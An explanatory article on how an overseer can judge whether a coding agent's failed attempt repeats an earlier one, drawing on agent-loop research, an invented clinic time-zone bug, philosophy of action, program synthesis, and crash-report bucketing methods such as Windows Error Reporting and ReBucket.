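# Telling When an Autonomous Agent Is Repeating the Same Failed Approach

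## Agent runs, failed attempts and the decision an overseer faces

A coding agent is a program that carries out software tasks with little human help. It reads files, edits code and runs tests until it finishes the job or reaches a limit. When an agent fails at a task, it often tries again, and the new attempt may be the same approach in a slightly different form. The overseer, the person or program watching the run, then has to decide whether the second failure repeats the first. Software engineers face a similar problem with crash and bug reports, where many reports may describe a single fault. How alike two failures look is not a reliable guide to whether they share a cause.

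### The agent cycle

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, defines such an agent as a large language model "running in a loop with tool access" and working towards a given goal. The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, does everything else. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) sets out this division in a short algorithm. The harness sends the model the task and the history so far. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command, the harness executes it, adds the output, called the observation, to the history and queries the model again. If the reply contains no tool call, the harness treats it as the final answer and the loop ends.

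*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small teaching agent whose loop takes only 18 lines of code. Ark's model can choose from five actions: list a directory, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish with a proposed change. Agents that search the web or manage a warehouse use the same loop with other tools.

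The AI company Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example in which a user asks the model to fix some failing tests. In the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second it reads the source file and the test file. In the third it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth it sends a closing message without calling a tool. By contrast, *What Is an AI Agent Loop?*, a guide from the programming-tool maker JetBrains, describes an agent that runs the tests, gets the same three failures, applies the same change as before and runs the tests again.

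Part of the reason is how the loop handles memory. A model retains nothing between requests and works only from the history that the harness sends. Ark's standing instructions include a line against repeating a read or a search, which helps as long as the earlier one is still in the history. But Ark begins every run with an empty memory, so a second run has no record of what the first one tried. Long runs have a milder version of this problem. When the history nears the model's input limit, Anthropic's software replaces the older part with a summary, and the company warns that specific early instructions may not survive. The details of a failed fix can presumably be lost the same way.

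### What a run leaves behind

In an invented example, a program prints the appointment list for a clinic in Paris. It stores every appointment in UTC, the world's reference time, and adds two hours before printing. This is correct in summer, but in winter Paris is only one hour ahead of UTC, so a 9:00 appointment in January prints as 10:00.

A test is code that runs part of a program and compares the result with the right answer. The clinic's test prints one January appointment and one July appointment, both of which should read 09:00, and halts at the first mismatch. On the faulty program it reports "expected 09:00, got 10:00". A patch is a change to the code, which programmers usually write as lines to remove and lines to add. A patch for the clinic might add one line to the formatter, the function that turns a stored time into printed text.

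When a program breaks, it often prints a stack trace, a record of the function calls in progress at that moment. If the test calls the function that prints the list, which calls the formatter, and the formatter breaks, the trace shows all three in order. CU Information Science's teaching text *Reading Python Tracebacks* explains that the last line of a Python trace describes what went wrong and the lines above it show where. An error message and a stack trace are therefore separate pieces of evidence, and one can change while the other stays the same.

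The trajectory is the ordered record of one whole run. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, write it as a sequence of triples,

(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ),

where each *t* is a thought that the model wrote down, each *a* an action and each *r* its result. In the clinic's case a triple might consist of the thought "January times are an hour late", the action of opening the formatter's file, and the text of that file. Bouzenia and Pradel studied 120 trajectories from three agents. The average length ran from 6 triples for one agent to 34 for another, so a person can read a few of these records closely but not thousands.

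An attempt is a stretch of a trajectory, or a whole run, that carries out one idea and ends in a checkable result. For example, an agent might edit the formatter and then run the tests. The idea is called the approach, and it includes both the agent's diagnosis of the problem and the kind of change it makes in response. Some researchers use "attempt" only for a whole run. The harness logs each tool call separately, but the log may not show where one idea ends and the next begins, so an overseer has to work that out.

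It usually helps to remove irrelevant differences between two records before comparing them, a step called canonicalization. If an agent searches for "offset" in the folder "clinic" and later sends the same request with the folder listed first, a letter-by-letter comparison treats the two calls as different. The RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* prevents this for JSON, a common text format for tool calls, by putting the named parts of a record into a fixed order, so that equal data gives equal text. Deciding which differences are irrelevant is harder than removing them. A rule that blanks out every clock time would usefully discard the time at which a test ran, but it would also erase the "10:00" from the clinic's error message.

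### Continue, warn or stop

An overseer who suspects a repeat can let the agent continue, warn it, or stop it. The overseer warns the agent by adding a message to the history that the model receives next. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that does this automatically. A second model inspects the trajectory every few steps, and if the agent keeps reading a file that has not changed, the system inserts a note telling it to stop and use the copy already in the history. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a small critic model adds feedback every 5 or 10 steps. The crudest way to stop an agent is to cap its turns or spending, which Anthropic's software allows. The cap applies regardless of what the agent is doing, so in Anthropic's own four-turn example, a two-turn limit would have ended the run just before the edit that fixed the tests.

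An overseer deciding whether to issue a warning or stop the agent can make two kinds of mistake. The overseer can treat two different failures as the same, a false merge, and may then cut off a promising line of work. The overseer can also treat two instances of the same failure as different, a false split, which leaves the agent spending money and time on a dead end.

Failed runs are often longer or more expensive than successful ones, but not for every agent. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) ran five models in seven harnesses on a single software task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for, against 81,510 for the median completed run. Because every run attempted the same task, differences in task difficulty cannot explain the gap, though weaker models and harnesses may. Bouzenia and Pradel found that RepairAgent's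 failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22, but that OpenHands used more input tokens in successful runs than in failed ones.

An overseer also can't just wait for the agent to give up. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of five models and asked each model, turn by turn, whether it could still finish. On runs that eventually failed, the models still answered yes more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would still have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

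Those lost percentage points come from what Lin and colleagues call false aborts, stops that end a run that would have succeeded. *StopLoss* (2026) uses "false-kill rate" for the share of otherwise successful runs that a monitor stops. Neither quantity is a rate of false merges, because an overseer can correctly recognise a repeat and still be wrong to stop the run if the agent was about to change course.

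JetBrains says that stopping an agent wrongly loses "almost nothing" compared with carrying on from an unclear state. *AgentStop* (2026), which concerns agents running on consumer devices, takes the opposite view. Stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes all the energy it has used, so stopping as early as possible can increase the total waste. The most evidence comes from *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 147,002 recorded runs to compare letting an agent continue with stopping it and starting afresh. Under a budget of 75,000 tokens, a stop at 20,000 leaves 55,000 for the replacement, which must explore the code again. A replacement that needs 60,000 fails. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of settings tested. In the setting with the most runs, under the 75,000-token budget, it solved 46.15% of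 tasks, against 41.53% when a trained predictor chose which runs to restart.

That result counts heavily against stopping early on a hunch. It counts for less against stopping an agent that has demonstrably failed twice in the same way, because at 20,000 tokens the predictor did no better than chance at telling good runs from bad ones on the same task. The loss from stopping also depends on how much work is discarded. Srinivasan and colleagues evaluated a stop that discards everything, whereas the JetBrains advice is to preserve the state of the work and pass it to a person, which takes some of that person's attention.

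A mistaken warning doesn't destroy any work, but the agent may follow bad advice. In a 15-day trial on live traffic at Meta, sessions with Wink used 5.3% fewer tokens than sessions without it. Agents can also ignore a warning, and did so in 37% of the unrecovered cases that Nanda and colleagues examined by hand.

### Four attempts at one bug

In the invented clinic case, the agent makes four attempts and restores the original code before each one.

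1. Attempt 1 subtracts a fixed hour in the formatter. January now prints correctly, but July prints as 08:00. The test reports "expected 09:00, got 08:00".
2. Attempt 2 subtracts the same fixed hour in a new helper function, `seasonal_shift`. The program calls this helper earlier, before it checks appointments against the clinic's opening hours. The July appointment reaches that check as 08:00, an hour before the doors open, and the program halts with "appointment outside opening hours". The stack trace ends in the opening-hours check, where attempt 1's ended in the test.
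3. Attempt 3 gives up the fixed hour. Every record names its time zone, and the patch converts each time by that zone's own rules. But the machine's time-zone data is missing, so the conversion falls back to UTC and the January appointment prints as 08:00. The test reports "expected 09:00, got 08:00", which is attempt 1's message to the letter.
4. A colleague restores the time-zone data. Attempt 4 then repeats attempt 3's commands exactly, with the same edit and the same test run. Both appointments print as 09:00 and the test passes.

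All four attempts run the same test command, so a comparison of commands must also include the edits. Within each row of the table, the same letter marks attempts that the comparison groups together.

| What the overseer compares | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, including edits | A | B | C | C |
| Error messages | A | B | A | no error |
| Ideas | A | A | B | B |

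No two rows agree. Which rows contain a false merge or a false split depends on whether "the same failure" means the same symptom, the same cause or the same idea. If the overseer picks any one of the three comparisons and stops the agent at the first match, the agent never reaches the working fix. Comparing ideas ends the run at attempt 2, comparing messages ends it after attempt 3, and comparing commands ends it as attempt 4 repeats the edit, just before the test that would have passed.

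## What it can mean for two failures to be the same

Saying that two attempts failed in the same way can mean any of five things. The table defines each meaning and lists which of the clinic's four attempts match under it. Attempt 4 passed, so it can match another attempt only in what the agent did.

| Criterion | Two attempts are the same when | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Same action | their commands and edits are equal after canonicalization | 3 and 4 |
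| Same symptom | the environment returned the same error message, stack trace or wrong output | 1 and 3 |
| Same cause | a single fault lies behind both failures, and neither would have happened without it | 1 and 2 |
| Same remedy | one minimal fix removes both failures | 1 and 2 |
| Same approach | they rest on the same diagnosis and make the same kind of change | 1 and 2; 3 and 4 |

Cause, remedy and approach agree about the three failed attempts, which makes the clinic an easy case. They often disagree.

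### A hard case for each criterion

Actions are the easiest thing to compare, but identical commands can try different things. If an agent runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again, the two test commands are identical but test different code. So when Bouzenia and Pradel labelled pairs of consecutive actions by hand, they counted a repetition only if the second action had no new effect on the agent or the code. Attempts 3 and 4 add a complication, because the code was the same in both but the machine's time-zone data differed.

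Symptoms are an unreliable guide to whether two failures have the same cause. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018), a study of tools that crash programs by feeding them random inputs, gives a small example. A faulty function, `format`, corrupts a piece of text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two other functions, `f` and `g`, both call `format`. An engineer who compares the last five calls in the stack traces sees `f` in one and `g` in the other, and so would count a single bug twice. If a second faulty function also corrupts the text before calling `prepare`, an engineer who compares only the last two calls sees `prepare` and `output` every time and would miss that there are two bugs. Comparing three calls gives the right answer in both cases, but the engineer could not know to choose three without already knowing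 the causes.

A failure may need two causes at once, which makes it harder to say whether two failures have the same cause. Suppose the clinic's weekly report crashes on Monday's appointment, which has no end time. The crash has two causes, the bad record and the reporting code's assumption that every appointment has an end time, and correcting either one prevents it. Now suppose the billing code also crashes on Monday's appointment, and the reporting code also crashes on Friday's, which has no end time either. The first crash shares a bad record with the billing crash and faulty code with the Friday crash, but the billing and Friday crashes have no cause in common. Having a cause in common therefore doesn't sort failures into distinct groups. An overseer could require all the causes to match, but then these would be three unrelated failures, which also seems wrong.

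The remedy criterion may offer a way round this. Klees and colleagues state it for two inputs that crash the same program. The inputs identify the same bug if a suitably minimal fix stops both of them from crashing it. A natural reading of "minimal" is that no part of the fix would remove either failure by itself. Suppose that twenty winter appointments come out an hour late, ten on a printed list and ten in reminder emails, and that a patch to the list code corrects only the first ten. Patching the email code as well would correct all twenty, but that is two fixes, because each patch corrects ten by itself. If both pieces of code get the time from one shared function, a patch to that function corrects all twenty, and no part of it corrects just ten. On this reading, the twenty late appointments are then one failure, even if the developer who found them only ever patched the list code.

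Someone still has to judge what counts as a fix. Murphy-Hill, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *The Design Space of Bug Fixes and How Developers Navigate It*, point out that engineers may have several ways to fix a bug, and that a change may only cover up a symptom. For example, deleting the clinic's opening-hours check would remove attempt 2's error message but leave the July appointment an hour early. Klees and colleagues call the nature of a distinct bug "a subjective question with no easy answer", and when they applied the criterion to a real program, they had to split one batch of changes into five fixes by hand. The criterion also needs some adapting for an agent. Klees and colleagues had one program and many inputs, whereas attempts 1 and 2 leave behind two different programs, with the faulty subtraction in a different place in each. The attempts share a fix only if "take off the hour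 in winter only" counts as one fix wherever the agent types it.

Computer scientists have long argued over when two algorithms are the same, which is close to asking when two approaches are the same. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) discuss Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. The usual version today divides and keeps the remainder, which replaces several subtractions with one step. Most mathematicians would call both of them the Euclidean algorithm, but someone who must run the method on a processor that can only subtract has good reason to call them different. Blass and colleagues also describe a third procedure that seems to them to use a different idea, but they don't guarantee that "the same idea" has a clear meaning. They conclude that no precise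 relation between programs captures "the same algorithm", partly because people disagree and partly because the right answer depends on what someone wants the algorithm for.

### Levels of description

Philosophers of action have a version of this problem that concerns a single act. In an example from Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts one action with four descriptions, while Alvin Goldman counts four actions. Goldman defines an act as an agent's having a certain property at a certain time, so two acts are the same only if they share all three (quoted and criticised in Pfeifer (1989), *Actions and Other Events*). Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, so he counts them as different acts. They are still connected, because the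 man turns on the light *by* flipping the switch, and not the other way round.

In attempt 1 the agent edited the formatter, subtracted an hour and assumed a constant offset. Davidson would count this as one attempt described at three levels. Goldman would count three actions, with the second done by doing the first and the third by doing the second. An overseer doesn't have to choose between them, because attempts 1 and 2 happened at different times and are separate events on either view. Calling them the same failure therefore can't mean that there was only one. Davidson observes that "the same thing" often just means something similar. For example, if Jones buys a leopard and Smith does the same thing, they have normally bought two different leopards.

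Whether two failures are the same depends on which descriptions fit both attempts. "Edited the formatter" fits attempt 1 but not attempt 2. "Assumed a constant offset" fits both. "Changed the code to correct the printed times" fits all four attempts, including the one that worked. An overseer will find no repeats if the descriptions are too detailed, and will see every new attempt as a repeat if they are too loose.

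Another of Davidson's points helps with choosing the level. A reason explains an action under some descriptions and not under others. The man's wish for light explains why he turned on the light but not why he alerted the prowler, even though Davidson counts these as a single action. Similarly, evidence can count against an attempt under one description and not under another. The July appointment that printed as 08:00 is evidence against assuming a constant offset, but not against editing the formatter, which may well be where the correct fix belongs.

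### Why similarity is not sameness

Calling two attempts the same whenever they are similar enough causes a problem, because sameness is transitive and similarity is not. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Suppose an overseer measures the difference *d* between attempts and treats any two as the same when *d* is at most some limit ε. If *d*(A, B) ≤ ε and *d*(B, C) ≤ ε, then for an ordinary distance it follows only that *d*(A, C) ≤ 2ε. After *n* such steps, the first and last attempts may be as much as *n*ε apart.

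An agent could walk from attempt 1 to something quite unlike it in this way:

- (a) It subtracts one hour from every time, as in attempt 1.
- (b) It stores the number 1 under a name.
- (c) It moves the number to a settings file.
- (d) It replaces the number with twelve, one for each month, all of them 1.
- (e) It changes the summer numbers to 0.
- (f) It replaces the monthly numbers with the exact dates on which the clocks change.
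- (g) It takes those dates from the machine's time-zone data.

Version (g) is the approach of attempt 3. It needs none of the code in version (a) and rests on a different diagnosis. Yet any two adjacent versions look like variants of a single attempt. Blass and colleagues describe the same gradual change in quicksort, a sorting method that begins by choosing one element, the pivot, and dividing the list around it. Some versions use the median of three elements as the pivot. Using five or seven elements instead would hardly make it a new algorithm, but continuing to add elements would eventually mean finding the median of the whole list, which is practically as hard as sorting it.

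Other researchers have responded to this difficulty by setting more modest goals. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) starts from a family of relations that each capture "the same algorithm" to some degree. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its main title with the paper by Blass and colleagues, proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no answer. A distance may suit a theorist, but an overseer eventually has to answer yes or no. Any cut-off then allows the same chain as before, in which each program counts as the same as the next but the first and last count as different.

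The clinic's chain does have a natural break between (d) and (e), though a text comparison would probably miss it. Going from (c) to (d) adds eleven numbers to the settings file and changes nothing the program prints. Going from (d) to (e) changes a few digits, and the July appointment comes out right for the first time. The break falls there because attempt 1 had already shown that January and July need different corrections, and (e) is the first version consistent with that fact, as are (f) and (g).

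### The "already refuted" test

This suggests treating two attempts as the same failure if the evidence that refuted the first already refuted the second. This proposed test is supported by an argument, but it is not an established standard.

Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be what would have to be true for the first and second attempts to succeed, and let *e* be the evidence from the first attempt's failure. The evidence refutes the first attempt if *e* and *R*₁ cannot both be true. The second attempt is the same failure if *e* and *R*₂ cannot both be true either. In the clinic, both fixed-hour attempts require one offset to be right all year, and the July result after attempt 1 rules that out.

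The argument for the test runs as follows.

1. An overseer asks whether two attempts are the same in order to decide whether the second is worth its cost.
2. An attempt is worth its cost only if it might succeed, or might bring out something that nobody yet knows.
3. If the evidence that refuted the first attempt also refutes the second, the second cannot succeed, and its failure only confirms what the record already established.
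4. If that evidence leaves the second attempt open, the second may succeed, however much it resembles the first.
5. So, for the overseer's purpose, the two are the same failure when the evidence that refuted the first already refuted the second, and different failures when it did not.

Premise 1 makes the question manageable. Blass and colleagues expect any worthwhile notion of sameness to suit some fairly specific purpose, and an overseer has such a purpose. Premise 3 is the easiest to attack. Attempt 2 was bound to fail, but its crash showed that the program checks the converted times against the opening hours, which could be useful to know later. A repeat can bring some progress by accident, so an attempt that counts as a match under this test was bound to fail but may still have been useful.

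In the clinic case, the test counts attempt 2 as the same failure as attempt 1, even though the function, message and stack trace are new. Attempt 3 does not match attempt 1, despite the identical message, because it allows the offset to vary. Attempt 4 does not match attempt 3 either, because attempt 3 failed on a machine without time-zone data, and the colleague then restored the data. If nobody had touched the machine, attempt 4 would have been the same failure again. Stopping the whole run at the first match, attempt 2, would still lose the working fix, so the test alone is not enough to decide when to stop.

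Program synthesis, where a computer searches for a program that fits given examples, has a formal precedent. In *Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning*, Feng, Bastani and colleagues (2017) discuss an example where the program must turn the list [1, 2, 3] into [1, 2]. A program that transforms each element can't do this, because its output is always as long as its input. Reversing or sorting the list fails for the same reason, so their synthesizer, Neo, doesn't need to try either. Neo finds a minimal set of facts that contradicts the example, then rules out every operation whose specification implies the same contradiction. Feng and colleagues call such operations "equivalent modulo conflict".

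In the longer example, the program must add the best two of five football scores, 82 and 76, to get 158. The candidate filters the list, takes some elements from the front and returns the first of them. No element is larger than 82, so the candidate can't produce 158 whatever the missing details are. Neo can rule out 63 other partial programs from this failure. Taking elements from the front of a list is equivalent to sorting it in this conflict, because neither can produce a larger element. The two are not equivalent in the [1, 2, 3] example, where taking the first two elements gives the right answer.

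Whether two attempts are the same in this sense depends on the evidence used to compare them. While that evidence stays fixed, the relation is transitive, so all the attempts that the July result rules out belong to one group. The relation may not be transitive over a whole run, because each failure can add evidence. For example, attempt B may repeat attempt A but fail in a way that also rules out attempt C, which A's failure had left open. An overseer should therefore check each new attempt against everything the run has established so far, not only against the previous attempt.

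### Objections and replies

Neo has an exact specification for every operation. An overseer of a coding agent rarely does, and the evidence is often ambiguous. Attempt 3 could succeed only if the time-zone rules were the right idea, the code applied them correctly, and the machine had the data. It failed with the same error message as attempt 1, but this time the January appointment, not the July one, had printed as 08:00. The result showed that at least one of the three conditions was not met, but not which one. An overseer who took it as a refutation of the idea would have blocked attempt 4. Such evidence refutes only the combination, so until someone finds out which part failed, the overseer should not call a new attempt a repeat if it changes any part. This caution can lead to false splits, because an agent can go on varying one part after another. Sometimes a quick check identifies the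 failed part, and in the clinic one command would have shown that the data was missing. Where no such check exists, an overseer may have to treat an attempt as refuted once the evidence makes success very unlikely. How unlikely depends on whether a false merge or a false split would do more harm.

A good idea can also fail because the agent carried it out badly. Bouzenia and Pradel describe a run in which RepairAgent, working on a bug labelled Compress_13, found a plausible fix, tried to refine it and submitted an empty patch by mistake. The agent was close to the correct patch at step 6, but the run went on to step 38. The empty patch's failure is no evidence against the fix the agent had in mind. This is a stronger objection to comparing approaches than to the test proposed here. An overseer who went by the agent's stated idea would count a proper second try as a repeat, while one who asked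 what the evidence refuted would see that the patch was empty and allow the second try. The second attempt still has to differ from the first in some way that bears on the evidence, or any failure could be excused as bad execution. Rewriting attempt 1's subtraction more neatly, for example, would not help the July appointment.

The last objection is that the agent may never have taken in the evidence. Bouzenia and Pradel judged that 6.5% of results in RepairAgent's failed runs had little or no effect on the agent's next action, compared with 0.9% in its successful runs. After one result indicated that its last fix had been empty, the agent set out to change some empty function arguments instead. An attempt can be "already refuted" even if the agent didn't know, because the test concerns the attempts and not the agent's diligence. If a second doctor doesn't read the patient's notes and prescribes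 a drug that the first doctor found useless, the patient has had the same failed treatment twice. What the doctor knew still matters for the next step, since a doctor who overlooked the notes may only need to see them. The case is different if the harness cut off the output before recording it, because the evidence is then missing from the trajectory and the second attempt may be the only way to get it.

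## How crash reports are grouped by stack trace

Developers want to group crash reports by cause, but a new report contains only symptoms. The most useful symptom is usually the stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the program crashed. Each call is a frame, and the top frame is the function that was running at the time. (Python prints this frame last.) A bucket is a group of reports that a system treats as having the same cause. The methods below all assume that crashes with the same cause tend to leave similar traces. They differ in which parts of the traces they compare and how much difference they allow.

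### Windows Error Reporting

Microsoft began collecting crash reports automatically in 1999. Ten years later its system, Windows Error Reporting, ran on about a billion computers and had received billions of reports. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes how the system sorts reports into groups called buckets. Ideally, each bucket would contain every report of one bug and no reports of any other, but Glerum and colleagues knew of no algorithm that achieves this. The system approximates it in two stages, one on the user's machine and one on Microsoft's servers.

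When a program crashes, the user's machine builds a label from the program's name, version and timestamp, the same three details for the module (the file of compiled code in which the crash happened), and the offset, which is the crashing instruction's position within the module. Reports with the same label go into the same bucket.

Suppose a calendar program crashes 4,660 bytes into a module called `dates.dll`. Every crash at that instruction gets the same label if the program and module versions match. If the developer then releases a new `dates.dll` without fixing the bug, the module's version changes and the offset probably does too, so new reports of the same bug go into a second bucket.

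Over 90% of reports stop there, because Microsoft already has enough data about the bucket and needs only the label. Otherwise the server can request a minidump, a small file that includes the stacks and selected memory.

Glerum and colleagues divide their bucketing rules, which they call heuristics, into two kinds. Expanding heuristics add detail so that different bugs get different buckets, and condensing heuristics remove or replace detail so that reports of the same bug share one. All seven facts in the basic label are expanding heuristics. The offset matters most, accounting for 68% of the 25 million buckets produced from a sample of 300 million reports.

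The engineers added condensing heuristics where they had seen one bug fill many buckets. One heuristic groups together all errors in which a program calls code in a module that Windows has already removed from memory. Another drops the offset if the processor was running instructions from the stack's own memory, presumably because the address is then close to arbitrary. Microsoft Office gives each assertion (a built-in check that reports an error when some condition fails) a permanent tag. The label contains this tag instead of the module information, so the bucket stays the same when a programmer moves the assertion elsewhere in the code.

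The second stage runs on the server, where a program called `!analyze` examines the minidump. By 2009 it contained some 500 heuristics in about 100,000 lines of code, and the team was adding roughly one heuristic a week. The most important of them look for the stack frame that most likely caused the error. They give each frame a priority from 0 to 5:

| Priority | Kind of frame |
|---|---|
| 0 | Functions known never to be the root cause, such as `memcpy`, which copies memory |
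| 1 | Core parts of the operating system, such as the kernel |
| 2 | Core drivers |
| 3 | Other operating-system code, such as the Windows shell |
| 4 | Most other code |
| 5 | Frames known to have caused an error, such as a function whose assertion failed |

The program selects the frame with the highest priority, or the one nearest the top of the stack if several tie. For example, a stack might contain, from the top, `memcpy` (priority 0), a kernel function (1), `LoadAppointments` (4) and `Main` (4). The crash happened inside `memcpy`, but the program attributes it to `LoadAppointments`. This is sensible because `memcpy` crashes when another function gives it a bad address. If the program always selected the top frame, it would put many unrelated bugs in a single `memcpy` bucket.

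The priorities rank code by how likely experience suggests it is to be at fault, but sometimes the faulty code isn't on the stack at all. Glerum and colleagues describe a wave of crashes in the part of Windows that records system events. The traces pointed to reputable code, so comparing them could not have revealed the cause. Counting the affected computers showed that 96% were running one company's device driver, far more than its market share could explain, and the company eventually found the bug in its driver.

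False merges also do less harm at scale. If two bugs share a bucket and a programmer fixes one of them, reports of the other keep arriving, so somebody can notice it. This only helps if the remaining bug keeps causing crashes and someone is still looking at the reports.

### Stack hashing

Few projects can maintain 500 hand-written rules. Engineers who test programs with random inputs may have thousands of crashes to sort, so they often use stack hashing instead. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value that is always the same for identical texts and almost always different for different ones. A stack-hashing tool computes a hash for each stack trace and puts crashes with equal hashes into one bucket. Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025) note in *GPTrace* that some tools, such as Crashwalk, hash the whole trace, while others, such as Honggfuzz, hash only some of the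 top frames.

The number of frames matters a great deal. Consider three stacks, written from the top down:

- P = (A, B, C)
- Q = (A, X, B)
- S = (A, B, D)

Hashing one frame puts all three crashes in the same bucket. Hashing two frames puts P and S together and leaves Q on its own. Hashing all three frames puts each crash in its own bucket. If the fault is in B, the three crashes belong together and only the one-frame hash groups them correctly, but that hash would also merge them with every other bug that crashes in A. The right number of frames depends on where the fault lies, as in Klees and colleagues' `format` example.

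A hash also cannot show that two traces are nearly the same, because one extra frame in the hashed part changes the whole value. Canonicalization helps a little, for example by leaving out function arguments, which vary from run to run. But a tool cannot easily account for every path a program may take to the same fault. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the life cycle of bugs in operating-system kernels, describes simple grouping by title or stack trace as prone to both false merges and false splits.

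Signatures of this kind are still in use. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well language models find bugs, identifies a crash by its fault type and up to three function names, ignoring frames from system libraries and testing tools. A crash counts only if three runs all produce the same signature. The designers chose stable signatures over finding the root cause, and accept that one bug may count several times if a model reaches it by different routes. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which has to score the same crash the same way every time.

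### ReBucket

*ReBucket* (Dang, Wu and colleagues, 2012) replaced the yes-or-no comparison with a measure of how similar two stacks are, to reduce the number of buckets that Windows Error Reporting created for a single bug. The method cleans the stacks, scores each pair, and groups the stacks by their scores.

The cleaning step removes "immune" functions, which are so simple or well tested that they are unlikely to contain the bug. The product team supplies the list. This is a cruder version of Microsoft's priority 0, since it removes the functions from the comparison entirely. The step also removes recursive functions, which call themselves and can fill a stack with uninformative copies of one frame.

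The scoring step uses a formula that Dang and colleagues call the Position Dependent Model. It expresses two assumptions. Frames near the top matter more, because the faulty function is usually near the top. And if two stacks come from the same bug, a function that appears in both should be at about the same depth in each. The formula first gives a score to a sequence *S* of functions that occur in the same order in both stacks:

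Q(S) = Σₖ e^(−c · min(pₖ, qₖ)) · e^(−o · |pₖ − qₖ|)

It then takes the best-scoring sequence and divides by the highest score possible:

sim(C₁, C₂) = max Q(S) ÷ (1 + e^(−c) + e^(−2c) + … + e^(−c(l−1)))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two stacks.
- *k* numbers the functions in the sequence *S*, and Σₖ adds up one term for each of them.
- *pₖ* and *qₖ* are the positions of the *k*-th function in *C*₁ and *C*₂, counted from 0 at the top.
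- *c* sets how quickly a match loses value with depth.
- *o* sets how much a match loses if the function is at different depths in the two stacks.
- *l* is the number of frames in the shorter stack.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, so each e^(−x) falls from 1 towards 0 as x grows.

The divisor has one term for each frame of the shorter stack, so identical stacks score exactly 1. (The formula as Dang and colleagues print it has one term too many, which would keep identical stacks slightly below 1.)

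For the earlier stacks P = (A, B, C) and Q = (A, X, B), with *c* and *o* both 0.5, the best common sequence is A, B. A is at position 0 in both stacks, so it contributes 1. B is at position 1 in P and position 2 in Q. The smaller position is 1 and the difference is 1, so B contributes e^(−0.5) · e^(−0.5) = e^(−1) = 0.368. The total is 1.368 and the divisor is 1 + e^(−0.5) + e^(−1) = 1.974, so the similarity is 1.368 ÷ 1.974 = 0.69. A hash of the top two frames would show only that the stacks differ.

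If both coefficients are 0, position has no effect and the score is the share of functions matched, here two out of three, or 0.67. Dang and colleagues report that accuracy fell dramatically with such fixed values.

In the last step, ReBucket sorts the stacks into buckets by distance, which it defines as 1 minus similarity. The distance between P and Q is therefore 0.307. Each stack starts in its own bucket, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest buckets until no pair is within a threshold *d*. P and Q count as two bugs if *d* is 0.30 but as one if *d* is 0.31.

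When groups contain several stacks, the program also needs a rule for the distance between groups, called a linkage rule. ReBucket uses the largest distance between a stack in one group and a stack in the other. Adding a stack R = (A, X, Y) while keeping *d* at 0.31 shows the effect.

| Pair | Functions matched | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | A, B | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| Q and R | A, X | 0.814 | 0.186 |
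| P and R | A | 0.506 | 0.494 |

Q and R are closest, so they merge first. P is close enough to Q to join it, but ReBucket uses the larger of P's distances to Q and R, and P is 0.494 away from R, so it stays out. Without R, the same threshold would have put P and Q together. If ReBucket had used the smallest distance instead, all three would have been in one bucket, even though P and R share only their top function.

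Using the largest distance prevents the chains described in the previous section, because every pair in a bucket must be within the threshold. But P and Q are now in different buckets, although the distance between them hasn't changed. Whether two reports count as the same bug can therefore depend on which other reports have come in.

ReBucket learns *c*, *o* and *d* from old reports that developers have already grouped. It tries values of *c* and *o* between 0 and 2 in steps of 0.1, and values of *d* between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. From these roughly 44,000 combinations, it keeps the one that best reproduces the developers' grouping. The values can vary from one product to another.

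Dang and colleagues tested the method on five Microsoft products, with an average of 1,198 crash reports each. They trained it on the earliest 20% of the reports and tested it on the rest. Its average F-measure was 0.88. To calculate this number, take one bug and one bucket. Precision is the share of the bucket's reports that come from the bug, recall is the share of the bug's reports that are in the bucket, and their F value is

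F = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Each bug receives the F value of the bucket that fits it best. The overall score is the average of these values, with more weight on bugs that have more reports, and it equals 1 for a perfect grouping.

One bug in Microsoft Access had 37 reports. ReBucket put 36 of them in one bucket and the last in another, and neither bucket contained reports of other bugs. The best bucket has a precision of 1 and a recall of 36/37, so F is 0.99. Windows Error Reporting spread the same reports over ten buckets, with at most eight in each. Its best bucket also has a precision of 1, but its recall is at most 8/37, so F is at most 0.36.

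Windows Error Reporting averaged 0.78 across the five products. ReBucket did better on four of them and very slightly worse on the fifth. Its gains came from merging reports more readily, which spread each bug's reports over fewer buckets but made the buckets somewhat less pure on every product. A team that feared false merges more than false splits might have preferred Windows Error Reporting.

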